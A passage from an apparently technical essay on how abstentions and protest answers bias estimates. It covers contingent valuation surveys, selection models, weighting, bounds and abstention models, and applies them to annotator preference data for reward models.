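The right treatment depends partly on the quantity being estimated. Some economists argue that respondents judge a whole policy, including who pays and how, so a protest is a legitimate vote against it. A government that wants to predict a referendum can reasonably count protests as zeros. If it wants to know how much people value the eagles, a protester's zero is probably too low.

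How researchers treat protest and unsure answers can change estimates of willingness to pay a great deal. In *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, Puri, Levers and Pradhananga (2026) asked Minnesota residents whether they would support a rise in property tax or rent to control invasive species in lakes. Of 213 people, 114 said yes, 17 said no for ordinary reasons, 35 said no in protest and 47 were unsure. The researchers' conservative estimate of average willingness to pay was $34.66 a year when they counted both the protesters and the unsure as votes against, and $70.34 when they dropped both groups.

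Puri and colleagues attribute the increase to the excluded people being less willing to pay, but their calculation assumes this by counting every excluded person as a no. The doubling comes from excluding unsure respondents as well as protesters, and the unsure group was larger. Excluding only the protesters would have raised the share saying yes from 54% to 64%.

In the German survey, by contrast, dropping protesters raised average bids by only 1% to 8%, depending on the question and the definition of protest. The effect may have been small because the survey asked about a higher price for familiar food, which is an ordinary way to pay, and because most protesters still offered to pay something.

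The New England data show that even the direction of the change can depend on the analysis. Halstead and colleagues calculated annual willingness to pay per person in several ways.

| Estimate | Protests counted as zero | Protests dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid | $9.80 | $14.46 |
| Mean from a model using the dollar amount | $7.93 | $11.66 |
| Median from a model using the logarithm of the amount | $7.00 | $9.00 |
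| Mean from the same logarithmic model | $20.43 | $15.77 |

The mean in the last row falls when protesters are removed, even though removing zeros raises a simple average. This is probably because protesters refuse at any price. Including them makes support seem to decline slowly as the price rises, so the logarithmic model predicts that a few people would pay very large sums. All the models fitted the data about equally well.

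None of these comparisons shows how the protesters would have answered if they had cooperated. *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1995) comes closer. It tested a recommendation, from a panel of social scientists advising the US government, to let people decline to vote in valuation surveys. The test used a questionnaire from Alaska's study of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. When the researchers counted people who chose the added "would-not-vote" option as "against", the split between "for" and "against" was the same as without the option. This suggests that most of these people would have voted against the programme if they had not been able to abstain. If so, deleting them would have exaggerated support.

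### Estimates that correct for who protests

Economists have also used selection models to estimate what protesters would pay. These models jointly estimate who protests and how much people would pay, and allow unrecorded traits to affect both.

The largest reported bias comes from *Protest Adjustments in the Valuation of Watershed Restoration Using Payment Card Data* (Collins and Rosenberger, 2007). Acid from mines has polluted the Cheat River in West Virginia. In 2004, the researchers invited 2,000 households near the river to take a survey, and 296 did. Of these, 170 said they would make a one-time donation to clean up the river, pledging $126 on average. Another 110 declined. The researchers classed 63 of them as true zeros, mostly because they could not afford to give, and 44 as protesters.

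A model fitted only to the people who pledged estimated that they would pay $97.61 on average. The selection model gave $24.39 for the same people and $10.09 for the protesters. $97.61 is four times $24.39, which is the 300% overestimate Collins and Rosenberger report.

The 300% is therefore a difference between two models' estimates for people who did pledge, not a comparison with a known true value or the effect of removing 44 protesters from an average. Collins and Rosenberger also kept the selection model's other estimates and assigned values to the protesters. The overall mean rose by 14% when they assigned the average value and fell by 10% when they assigned zero.

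The 300% figure is itself doubtful, because the researchers used a different formula to convert each model's results into dollars. Applying the first model's formula to both sets of published coefficients, for someone with the average characteristics of those who pledged, gives about $94 for the first model and $82 for the selection model, so the first estimate is only 15% higher. The selection model's published average of $24 is also hard to reconcile with the pledges, since two thirds of them were for $50 or more and the model treats each pledge as the amount the person would actually pay. Collins and Rosenberger suggest that people inflated their pledges because no money changed hands, but their survey didn't collect data on real donations. Their evidence that protesters value the river somewhat less than similar people who pledged is more credible than the 300% figure.

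Strazzera, Genius and colleagues (2001) found a bias in the same direction in *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay*. They asked what people would pay to use forests for recreation, first with a yes-or-no question about a set amount and then with an open question. Ignoring the protests gave a higher estimate than a selection model that included them. Collins and Rosenberger describe this bias as much smaller than the one they found. They add that most, but not all, of the few earlier studies using such models found that protesters valued the good less than people who paid.

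Grammatikopoulou and Olsen (2013) found the opposite in a Greek study, *Accounting protesting and warm glow bidding in Contingent Valuation surveys*, which asked more than 300 people what they would pay to conserve a wetland. Removing protesters underestimated the wetland's value by as much as 46% compared with their selection model. Removing people who seemed to be paying partly for the pleasure of giving made no significant difference.

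Grammatikopoulou and Olsen classed 29% of the zero bids as protests. An earlier version of the study, *Does exclusion of protest zeros and warm-glow bidders cause selection bias* (Grammatikopoulou, Olsen and Pouta, 2012), gives 29% as the share of all responses, which would mean many more protesters. Even at the higher figure, protesters would have to value the wetland about four times as much as everyone else to account for a 46% shortfall on their own. Part of the shortfall may come from the model raising its estimates for people who did bid, whereas the Cheat River model lowered them.

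These results support Halstead and colleagues' argument that nobody can know the direction of the bias beforehand. A person may protest because they care about eagles a great deal or only a little. Halstead and colleagues suggest reporting a range that counts protesters' values as zero at the low end and as the sample average at the high end. But the high end is too low if protesters value the good more than other people do, as the Greek study suggests they can.

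Calia and Strazzera warn in *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses* that selection models sometimes give estimates too imprecise to show whether there is any bias. Rankin and Robinson recommend offering a "don't know" option, asking everyone who chooses it or bids zero for a reason, and comparing protesters with other respondents. If the groups differ, they advise reporting results with and without the protesters. Their review also cites a 2017 study in which multiple imputation, which fills in each missing bid with several plausible values, left less bias than a standard selection model. *Prevalence of Missing Values and Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation*, a review of dental studies, recommends the same method. Puri and colleagues still find no consensus on how to model protests alongside "don't know" answers.

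### What the protesters object to

The reasons people give for refusing to price a river mostly have nothing to do with holding it sacred. On the Cheat River, 81% of protesters said that someone else should pay for the clean-up, and the rest doubted that the campaign could raise enough money. In Minnesota, 54% of protesters opposed any increase in property tax, whatever its purpose, and 17% distrusted the government or the programme. The others wanted the money to come from elsewhere, wanted everyone or someone else to pay, or would support only taxes for individual lakes.

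Puri and colleagues surveyed people on the mailing list of a Minnesota lake advocacy group, who were more concerned about invasive species than residents in general. Only 4% of them protested, compared with 16% of residents.

Some protesters give moral reasons when a survey lists them as an answer. In New England, 37% of protesters said they refused to put a dollar value on the animal, while 63% objected to the method of payment. In the German survey, about a fifth of the reasons given by protesters who bid zero were that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate. The Cheat River survey listed no such reason, so it can't be used to estimate how many people held this view. Halstead and colleagues caution that people may choose whichever listed reason sounds best.

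Some evidence suggests that protesters object to more than how they would pay, so a different payment method may not win them over. Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues (2024) found that people were more willing to contribute to conservation through crowdfunding than through the other payment method they tested, but people who distrusted institutions were more likely to choose the status quo under both. Collins and Rosenberger cite two studies from 2000 that also suggest a more general objection. One found that protest rates did not differ between payment methods, and the other found that the same negative attitudes to paying underlay protests against different methods and institutions.

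People may also refuse because they believe they already have a right to the good. Someone who thinks a mining company had no right to pollute the river may see a request for a donation as an attempt to sell them their own property. Economists could instead ask how much compensation people would accept for leaving the river polluted, but this produces much higher values, and standard guidance advises against it. Such a refusal is a moral objection, but the person may still be willing to put a price on the damage and charge the company for it.

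Protesters' donations help to distinguish these motives. In the year before the New England survey, 36% of those who refused to put a dollar value on wildlife had donated to wildlife management, giving $27.58 on average across the group. Among those who objected to the payment method, 18% had donated and the average was $5.23. Among respondents who did not protest, 38% had donated and the average was $34.

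People who refuse to price an eagle may therefore still spend money to protect one, as Raz's account of friendship would allow. When asked to imagine receiving $1,000, the moral refusers said they would give an average of $24 to wildlife, compared with $76 for respondents who did not protest. These answers don't suggest that the refusers value eagles more than other people do, though the averages are rough because there were only about 36 moral refusers.

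### What carries over to judgments of text

Annotators judging the mining pair face no tax bill for what they recommend, so the most common reasons for protest in Minnesota and on the Cheat River largely disappear. They could still object to pricing the hill, distrust the organisation asking, or believe that other people should decide. The average protest rate of 18% is therefore a poor guide to how many annotators will abstain.

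Annotators also have a way to object that survey respondents lack. Respondents who object to pricing a river's restoration can only refuse to answer or bid zero, because naming a sum would mean accepting the question's terms. An annotator who objects to pricing the hill can pick response B, which doesn't price it. The valuation surveys are a closer parallel when both responses price the hill.

When someone refuses in protest to price a public good, economists can cautiously count the bid as zero. If few people would pay to keep a river polluted, this is unlikely to overstate the value of cleaning it. Pairwise comparisons have no equivalent minimum, because the reward gap can favour either response. Counting an abstention as half a vote for each response would record the annotator as indifferent. A developer who wants a cautious range would have to calculate the result twice, once with every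 abstention counted for response A and once with every abstention counted for response B.

The size of the biases doesn't carry over either. A few large bids can dominate the average bid. In the German survey, removing unusually high bids cut the average extra payment for six eggs from €0.97 to €0.58, a far larger change than removing protesters caused. An annotator has only one vote on a comparison, however strongly they feel, so a 46% error in willingness to pay has no equivalent in log-odds.

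Predicting which annotators will abstain may well be difficult too. Halstead and colleagues tried to identify protesters from 17 characteristics, including age, income, education, hunting and attitudes to wildlife, but their model correctly identified only 28% of them. A developer who records annotators' age and nationality may do no better, and weighting the remaining answers by those traits would then leave much of the bias in place.

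The German survey also suggests that abstentions may reveal only some objections, since most people who gave a protest reason still named a price. Annotators may likewise object to a comparison but still pick a response, and a developer who asks for reasons only when someone abstains will miss those objections.

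## Correcting for abstentions with weights, selection models and bounds

Sometimes a developer has the answers and a log of who abstained, but can't run another experiment. The developer can then give some answers more weight, fit a selection model that estimates people's choices together with their decisions to answer, or calculate bounds on how much the abstentions could matter. These methods assume that everyone who abstained has a hidden preference, and their output doesn't show when someone has none.

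The mining pair with 100 annotators is a convenient test because the right result is known. If everyone had to choose, 46 of the 100 would pick A. The developer sees 43 choices of A, 27 of B and 30 abstentions.

### Weighting answers by response propensity

Weighting divides each answer by its response propensity. The developer trains the reward model to maximise

Σ [R / π(X)] × log P(Y),

where R is 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention, π(X) is the response propensity of someone with recorded traits X, and P(Y) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice. If one person in four with certain traits answers, each of their answers counts four times, once for the annotator who gave it and three times for similar annotators who abstained.

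A logistic regression on the log of who saw each comparison can predict R from X, and its predictions supply the weights. In the example, the 60 willing annotators always answer, so their answers have a weight of 1. The 40 reluctant annotators answer a quarter of the time, so theirs have a weight of 4. The weighted counts are

A: 42 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 46

B: 18 × 1 + 9 × 4 = 54

This restores A's true support of 46% and the true reward gap of −0.16.

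Weighting can also restore the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, annotators answered 95% of ordinary comparisons and 20% of those about sacred goods. Weighting these answers by about 1.05 and 5 respectively brings the fitted value of saving money from 0.65 back to 0, the value it would have if no annotator abstained.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. By a standard formula, the 70 weighted answers carry about as much information as 45 unweighted ones. Ten people now hold 40% of the weight, and the result would have been a tie if two of them had picked A instead of one. If a random ten of the 40 reluctant annotators answer, the chance that at least two pick A is about one in four.

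Weighting assumes that answers are missing at random given X. If the developer hasn't recorded who is reluctant, everyone appears to have a propensity of 70%. Every answer then gets a weight of 1.43, and A's share stays at 61%. Recording a related trait may help only a little. Suppose three quarters of the reluctant annotators practise a religion, compared with a quarter of the willing ones. Weighting by religious practice lowers the estimate only to 59%, because reluctant people are still underrepresented among both the religious and the non-religious annotators who answer.

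Weighting also needs at least some answers from every kind of annotator on every kind of prompt. If everyone refuses a prompt, there is nothing to weight, and if one person in a hundred answers, that answer gets a weight of 100. Very large weights are therefore a warning sign, and so is a difference in recorded traits between the weighted respondents and everyone who saw the comparison. But passing these checks doesn't prove that the correction worked. In the religion example, the weighted respondents match the full group's religious practice exactly, but their answers still overstate A's support by 13 points.

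The method is better justified when researchers, not annotators, decide which labels are missing. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies how to spend a limited budget for labelling AI outputs. Some items get a true label, some get only a preference and some get neither. The selection can depend on recorded features but not on the unseen label, so the labels are missing at random by design.

### Doubly robust estimation

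A doubly robust estimate adds a second model, m(X), which predicts the probability that someone with traits X picks A. With Y equal to 1 for A and 0 for B, the estimated support for A is the average over all n annotators:

(1/n) Σ { m(X) + [R / π(X)] × [Y − m(X)] }.

The first term is a prediction for everyone, including those who abstained. The second corrects it using the weighted errors on the answered comparisons. The estimate is right in large samples if either m or π is right. If the developer wrongly sets m to 61% for every annotator but has the right propensities, the weighted errors lower the estimate from 61% to 46%. If the developer instead sets every propensity to 70% but correctly predicts 70% for willing annotators and 10% for reluctant ones, the predictions already average 46% and the errors cancel. With both mistakes, the estimate stays at 61%.

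Both models use only recorded traits, so this approach protects against modelling those traits badly but not against omitting an unrecorded trait that matters. A large difference between the weighted estimate and the average prediction shows that at least one model is wrong, but the two can agree even when both models omit the same trait.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to preference data to guard against errors in the preference model or in the reference policy, the language model from which training starts. It doesn't address abstentions.

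### Two recent corrections for exposure and silence

Two methods from 2026 address related selection problems in shopping records and chatbot users' behaviour, but neither was designed for annotators who abstain from comparisons.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, start from the fact that people can only compare things they have come across. Their data come from a Taiwanese online wine shop, with 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers. If a customer bought one category of wine and not another, the researchers count this as a preference for the first. Popular categories would otherwise dominate the comparisons, so they estimate a probability π that each category is available to customers and multiply the two probabilities for a pair:

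π(j, k) = π(j) × π(k).

They then weight each comparison by 1/π(j, k) in a logistic model much like Bradley–Terry. If customers encounter one category half the time and another a tenth of the time, the pair has a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 20. The method recommended wines better than a popularity benchmark, especially wines from categories the customer hadn't bought before. However, this comparison tests the whole model and not just the weights.

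Multiplying the two items' probabilities makes sense for exposure but not for refusal, which can depend on which responses are paired. Annotators might accept 90% of the comparisons involving response A and 90% of those involving response B, but refuse to rank A against B. The formula would predict an 81% answer rate for that pair. The probabilities also depend only on the items, so they can't represent a customer or annotator who avoids a comparison because of their preferences.

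The second method, ImplicitRM, learns from actions such as copying a chatbot's response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a copy happens only when a user likes the response and is also inclined to act. Silence could therefore come from a user who likes the response but doesn't act, one who dislikes it and would otherwise have acted, or one who neither likes it nor acts. If y is the estimated probability of liking a response and t the probability of acting, the chance that a silent user likes it is

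y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

When y is 0.6 and t is 0.5, the method treats each silence as 43% of a positive label and 57% of a negative one. Training alternates between updating these shares and updating the two models that estimate y and t.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding labels in three existing datasets. On HelpSteer, its predictions explained 31% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12% when they treated every silence as a dislike. Plain propensity weighting explained 6% and a basic doubly robust method 10%, probably because both still treated silence as dislike, and weighting doesn't help much when the labels are wrong.

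ImplicitRM's objective is unbiased if the estimated shares are correct, but copying alone reveals only the product of y and t. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like a response and half of those copy it, or that 50% like it and 60% of those copy it. The model has to separate y from t by other means. It also assumes that liking and acting are independent given the prompt and response, which rules out the case of most concern here, where people abstain because of what they prefer. Its main difficulty, the lack of definite negative labels, doesn't arise in comparisons, because an annotator who dislikes A can pick B.

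### Modelling the choice and the decision to answer together

Selection models allow answering to depend on the unseen answer. The economist James Heckman developed the standard version in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. It has two equations:

R = 1 if k + u > 0, where k depends on X and Z;

W = g + σε, where g depends on X, and W is seen only if R = 1.

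W is the outcome, such as a wage. The errors u and ε are normally distributed and represent all unrecorded factors. If their correlation, ρ, is positive, the unrecorded factors that make people more likely to answer also tend to go with higher outcomes. Z affects whether people answer but not what they would answer.

Among people who answer, the average outcome is

g + ρσλ, where λ = φ(k) / Φ(k).

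Here φ is the height of the normal curve at k, and Φ is the area under the curve up to k. λ is 0.20 when 90% of people answer and 1.27 when 25% do, so the correction is larger when fewer people answer. In the two-step version, the analyst first estimates k from who answered, then calculates λ for each person and includes it in the regression for W.

A choice between two responses isn't a number like a wage, so the analyst instead fits the probabilities of the three things an annotator can do:

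P(answers and picks A) = Φ₂(g, k; ρ)

P(answers and picks B) = Φ₂(−g, k; −ρ)

P(abstains) = 1 − Φ(k)

Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables with the given correlation both fall below the given values. The reward gap g is on a different scale from the Bradley–Terry gap because this model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Support of 73% corresponds to a gap of 1 in Bradley–Terry log-odds but 0.61 here.

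With one pair and no Z, this model can't correct anything. It fits the counts of 43, 27 and 30 perfectly with ρ at 0 and A's support at 61%, and equally well with ρ at about 0.75 and support at 46%. As ρ goes from −1 to 1, the estimate covers the whole range from 73% to 43%.

### Changing the cost of skipping

Z supplies the missing information. It could be how long skipping takes. A developer could randomly assign half the annotators to an interface where skipping takes one click and the other half to one where it takes 20 seconds. The delay might, for example, raise the answer rate of reluctant annotators from 25% to 75%.

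| Cost of skipping, per 100 annotators | Pick A | Pick B | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 43 | 27 | 30 |
| 20 seconds | 45 | 45 | 10 |

The delay brings in 20 more answers, of which only two favour A. This suggests that the remaining abstainers also lean towards B. If they resemble those 20, one of the last ten would pick A, and total support for A would be 46%. Fitting the binary form of Heckman's model to both rows gives about 45%, with ρ near 0.8. This estimate is slightly off because the model assumes a smooth normal distribution, but the example has two distinct groups of annotators.

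The delay must not affect which response people pick. If half of the 20 extra answers were random clicks from people who wanted to avoid the wait, the second row would contain 49 choices of A and 41 of B. Extending the pattern to the last ten annotators would put A's support at 52%, wrongly giving it the majority. The developer can check for random clicks by looking for very fast answers, or by repeating some comparisons with the responses in the opposite order.

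Health researchers have used selection models when refusing a test may be related to its result. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, studied HIV testing in rural South Africa, where only 45% of the women contacted agreed to a test. Of those tested, 27% were HIV positive. Estimating the other women's results from recorded traits such as age and education gave an overall rate of 28%. The selection model gave 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 41%.

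They call randomised incentives the ideal choice for Z, but had to use what the survey offered. In the last ten weeks, interviewers gave a food voucher to the first person they met in each household, and an earlier evaluation found that this raised participation by 25 percentage points. Among people who took the test, HIV was more common in those who had received a voucher, which suggests that the voucher persuaded people who would otherwise have concealed their status. Who conducted the interview also affected participation. For women, the estimate was 39% using only the voucher and 37% using only the interviewers, and this agreement makes the result more credible. For men, the two estimates were 33% and 21%, with wide intervals, so the direction is plausible but the size is unclear.

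The researchers also tried other joint distributions for the errors, because assuming the wrong one can bias the result. With a normal distribution, the estimate for women was 35% when the model used both the voucher and the interviewers, so the choice of distribution mattered less here than whether the model allowed for selection.

### Signs that a selection model has failed

In *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (2015), McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues report that fitting these models may fail to converge, or ρ may go to −1 or 1. The model can then imply absurd results, such as that everyone who refused a test is HIV positive. The usual standard errors are also too small, because they don't fully account for the uncertainty in the model's parameters. They instead resampled whole clusters of households and refitted the model each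 time. For men in Zambia, the corrected prevalence was 16.3%, compared with 12.1% among those tested, but the interval ran from 11.0% to 18.4% and so included the uncorrected figure.

A selection model can appear to fit normally even when the data contain little information about ρ. In *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses*, Calia and Strazzera found that the likelihood can be nearly flat, meaning that very different values of ρ explain the data almost equally well. The usual standard errors are then unreliable, so they used the likelihood profile. They fixed ρ at one value after another, refitted everything else each time, and kept the values for which the fit was not much worse than the best. In some cases, the resulting interval for ρ was too wide to show whether there was selection bias.

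Calia and Strazzera still prefer the selection model to deleting the protests, because it includes this uncertainty in the estimate, whereas deletion amounts to setting ρ to 0 and treating that value as certain. This is a good argument for reporting the interval, but a weaker one for training a reward model on the single best estimate, which could change considerably with a few more answers. The interval also depends on the errors having the assumed distribution and on Z affecting only whether someone answers.

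### Adding abstentions to the Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians have also built a selection model specifically for paired comparisons. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, combine the Bradley–Terry model with an indicator for each comparison that shows whether the answer is missing. Dittrich and Hatzinger (2011), in *Paired Comparison Preference Models*, a set of lecture slides based on that work, give the formulas. For a comparison of items j and k,

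log-odds of abstaining = α + β if the person would pick j, and α − β if the person would pick k.

If every β is 0, people who would pick j abstain as often as those who would pick k, and deleting abstentions is harmless. In the 100-annotator example, 3 of the 46 people who prefer A abstain and 27 of the 54 who prefer B do, so α and β are both about −1.33.

The likelihood has the form described earlier for missing answers, so the probability of an abstention adds up both possible choices:

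P(abstains) = P(j) × P(abstains | j) + P(k) × P(abstains | k).

The analyst fits the model once with every β fixed at 0 and once with the βs free. If the second version fits much better, that is evidence that the answers are missing not at random.

A separate α and β for each comparison would again leave three unknowns and only two independent proportions. The model therefore gives each item its own α and β and adds the two items' values in each comparison. Four items make six comparisons, which provide 12 independent proportions if there is no tie option, and the model has 11 unknowns. The model has enough equations because it assumes that an item affects abstention in the same way whatever its opponent, and the data provide only a limited check on this assumption.

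Dittrich and colleagues applied the model to a survey in which people compared five qualities of teachers, and found little evidence that answers were missing not at random. This is unsurprising, since few people have reason to hide whether they value good structure over good classroom management.

Dittrich and Hatzinger describe a more contentious survey, which gave a different result. In it, 98 students in Vienna compared four hostile statements about the consequences of immigration, such as that foreigners increase crime or threaten the country's culture. Students could answer "can not say", which the analysis treated as undecided, or "refuse to say", which it treated as missing. They refused 85 of the 588 comparisons, or 14%. Adding the four βs reduced the deviance by 39.8. If refusals were unrelated to the hidden answers, an improvement this large would occur by chance about once in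 20 million times.

The direction of the bias is less clear. According to the slides, the estimates mean that students who would have picked the culture statement over the crime statement had 25 times the odds of refusing. But the slides also report that the correction lowered the culture statement's score, and restoring hidden support for a statement should normally raise its score. One of these directions is probably reversed. The model also adds the two items' βs regardless of which comes first, so reordering the statements produces a different model and could change the estimates. Using the difference between the two βs would avoid this. The survey is therefore better evidence that refusals can be informative on a contested subject than it is evidence of what the students who refused believed.

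The original method lists every possible combination of answers and missing answers. Five items give ten comparisons and about a million combinations, so the method can't handle a dataset with thousands of responses. A reward model that treats comparisons as independent doesn't need this list, because the formula for P(abstains) applies to one comparison at a time. The developer could train a second output to predict abstention from the prompt, the responses and each possible choice. But a flexible network could fit the abstentions in many ways, and without something like a randomised penalty for skipping, the result would depend heavily on how the developer designed the network.

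### Bounds that make no assumption about who abstained

Bounds avoid guessing how the abstainers would choose. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from around 1990. For A's support, the bounds are

lowest = share who pick A

highest = share who pick A + share who abstain

In the example, A's support lies between 43% and 73%, and the reward gap lies between −0.28 and 0.99. With the penalty strength τ at 0.1, the trained model could favour B by up to about 17 to 1 or A by up to about 20,000 to 1. These figures describe only the 100 annotators. To apply them to a larger population, the developer must also allow for sampling error, which widens the range for A's support by 9 or 10 percentage points at each end.

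If every abstainer has a hidden preference, the bounds must contain the true share for these annotators, but they may be too wide to use. In the South African survey, McGovern and colleagues report a range of 12% to 68% for women, which they consider too wide to be informative. The width of the range equals the abstention rate, so bounds work best when few people abstain or one side has a large lead. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, 30% of responses were coin flips, but the majority patients' pooled share lies between 62% and 92%, so they keep their lead even if every flip counts against them.

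Randomising how long annotators must wait to skip narrows the range of possible support for A without a selection model. In the group with the 20-second delay, 45 of the 100 people pick A and ten abstain, so A's support is between 45% and 55%. This assumes that the delay doesn't change anyone's pick, but it doesn't require normally distributed errors.

For a whole dataset, the developer has to decide which result to bound, because labels such as A and B have no consistent meaning across prompts. To bound how much the reward model favours pricing sacred goods, the developer can train it once with every abstention on the relevant prompts counted as a choice of the response that names a price, and once with every abstention counted as a choice of the other response. The true value should lie between the two results if the model is simple, though in a large network the labels on other prompts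 could also affect the result.

### Finding the point where the majority changes

A sensitivity analysis varies m, the share of abstainers who would pick A, between the extremes of 0 and 1. Total support for A is then 0.43 + 0.30 × m.

| Abstainers who would pick A | Support for A among all 100 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 61%, as among those who answered | 61% | 0.47 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.20 |
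| 23% | 50% | 0 |
| 10%, the true figure | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0% | 43% | −0.28 |

The majority changes when the share of abstainers who would pick A falls to 23%. The developer can consider whether a share that low is plausible, given that 61% of those who answered picked A. This share is easier to discuss than a value of ρ, and people who know the community near the hill can help judge it.

To do the same with a reward model, the developer first trains it on the answered comparisons, then fills in the abstentions using

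log-odds that an abstainer picks A = r(A) − r(B) + δ,

and trains it again. Setting δ to 0 assumes that abstainers choose like everyone else. A negative δ makes them less favourable to A, where A stands for the response with some chosen feature, such as naming a price. The developer repeats this for a range of δ and notes where the model's preference changes. In the example, this happens at about −1.7, where the abstainers' odds of picking A are a fifth of those among people who answered.

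The range of δ is hard to choose. One reference point is the kidney experiment, where the implied 71% for coin-flippers, against 89% for those who voted, gives a δ of about −1.2. Applying that δ to the mining pair would leave A ahead with 53%, although its true support is 46%, so a plausible value from a study on another subject would still give the wrong winner. The sign is uncertain too, since protesters in valuation surveys have appeared to value public goods more than other people in some cases and less in others. A developer without evidence from its own annotators should therefore try δ on both sides of zero. If the preferred response changes within that range, asking even a few of the 30 abstainers for their choice would be more useful than a more elaborate model of the 70 answers.

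## Modelling abstention as an answer of its own

Weights, selection models and bounds all assume that people who abstain have a hidden choice. If some of them have none, a developer can instead treat abstaining as a possible answer and fit a model that predicts how often people give it. On the mining pair, where 43 of 100 annotators pick A, 27 pick B and 30 abstain, the log-likelihood becomes

43 × log P(A) + 27 × log P(B) + 30 × log P(abstain).

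Modelling abstention as its own answer doesn't assign the 30 people who abstained to either response. With only one pair, the model can match any three percentages, so the developer learns nothing new. Across many pairs, abstentions become evidence about the rewards, but only if the developer has the right formula for how the chance of abstaining depends on them.

### Five formulas for abstaining

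McElfresh and colleagues wrote five such formulas, each for a different reason to abstain. Every possible answer gets a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the table, u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, D is the size of the difference between them, and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. Swapping A and B in the score for picking A gives the score for picking B.

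| The person abstains when | Score for picking A | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| The difference is large | u(A) − u(B) | 2D − λ |
| Both options are poor | u(A) | λ |
| Both options are good | u(A) | 2 × the lower utility − λ |
| Neither option is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

The first four formulas predict very different chances of abstaining for the same pairs. The next table gives these chances when a poor option has a utility of −2 and a good one has a utility of 2. λ is 1 for the two difference formulas and 0 for the other two.

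| Formula | Both poor | Both good | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 58% | 58% | 5% |
| Large difference | 16% | 16% | 95% |
| Both poor | 79% | 6% | 12% |
| Both good | 6% | 79% | 0.2% |

McElfresh and colleagues find the large-difference formula counterintuitive and include it for completeness. The fifth formula needs a utility for each feature. In the earlier example, response A scored 8 on economic benefit and 2 on respect for the community, while B scored 3 and 9. A's smallest advantage is −7, on respect, and B's is −5, on economic benefit, so with λ at 0 the annotator abstains 99% of the time.

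In all five formulas the abstention score cancels from the odds between A and B, so deleting one person's abstentions leaves those odds unchanged, as in the softmax result described earlier. Keeping them can still be useful. Under the "both poor" formula, lowering both utilities by the same amount raises the abstention rate, so the rate indicates how good the pair is overall relative to the person's threshold, which the Bradley–Terry model can't reveal.

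### How the same people answer when they have to choose

McElfresh and colleagues also describe what such a person does in a forced choice. The person draws one of the three answers with the probabilities above and gives it if it is A or B. If the draw is an abstention, the person tosses a weighted coin. With probability q they redraw until they get A or B, and with probability 1 − q they pick one of the two at random. The chance of picking A is therefore

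P(A) + P(abstain) × [q × P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q) / 2],

which simplifies to

q × P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q) × [P(A) + P(abstain) / 2].

When q is 1, the forced answers match what remains after deleting abstentions, and when q is 0, they match the result of counting each abstention as half a vote for each option. The equation printed in the paper swaps the two weights, contradicting the verbal description. The swap doesn't affect the model's fit, because q is estimated from the data, but anyone relying on the printed equation would interpret q backwards.

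The pooled results of the first kidney study imply a q of about 0.54, but the rule doesn't fit every question. On the tenth question, the majority patient received 81% of the votes when coin flips were dropped and 64% when they were split, but 90% when everyone had to choose. For one person, the forced share must lie between the other two. A group's share can fall outside that range if the people who abstain have different preferences from those who vote.

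### Which formula fits which person

The second kidney study tested the formulas on individuals. McElfresh and colleagues had 132 people in each of two groups, after removing those who failed attention checks by giving a kidney to a patient who had already died. Everyone made 40 comparisons of randomly generated patients, with the same three features as in the first study. Again, only one group could flip a coin. The researchers removed 26 people from that group who never flipped it, leaving 106.

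They fitted each formula to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. They also tested a standard logit model, random answering and a small neural network. The table shows how many people each model fitted best.

| Model | Could flip a coin (106 people) | Had to choose (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both poor | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
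| Neither better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random answering | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

These rankings use the models' training answers according to the paper's text, but held-out answers according to the table's caption. The caption is almost certainly right, because the neural network fitted its training answers so closely that it would have ranked first for nearly everyone on those answers.

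No single model suited everyone, but less is known about any one person than the counts suggest. Among those who could flip a coin, the median log-likelihood per held-out answer was −0.83 for the "both good" formula, −0.85 for the small-difference formula and −0.90 for the logit model. A difference of 0.05 per answer adds up to 1 over 20 answers, making a person's answers 2.7 times as probable under one model as under the other. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so even if everyone followed the small-difference formula, another formula would sometimes score higher on a person's held-out answers.

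In the group that had to choose, both difference formulas had a median of −0.47, compared with −0.55 for the logit model. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that their formulas describe people's decisions more accurately, even when people can't abstain. A simpler explanation may be that the difference formulas double the effect of the utility weights, because the score for A minus the score for B is 2 × [u(A) − u(B)]. The researchers limited each weight to between −1 and 1. If that limit was too tight for people who chose very consistently, the doubling alone would have improved the fit. The "both poor" and "both good" formulas lack this doubling, and they did no better than the logit model.

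The fifth formula did worst of the five, but its poor fit may have little to do with abstaining. It also predicts choices badly. It scores an option only by its weakest feature, so a large advantage on the other two has no effect. The poor fit therefore may not mean that few people abstain because of conflict between features.

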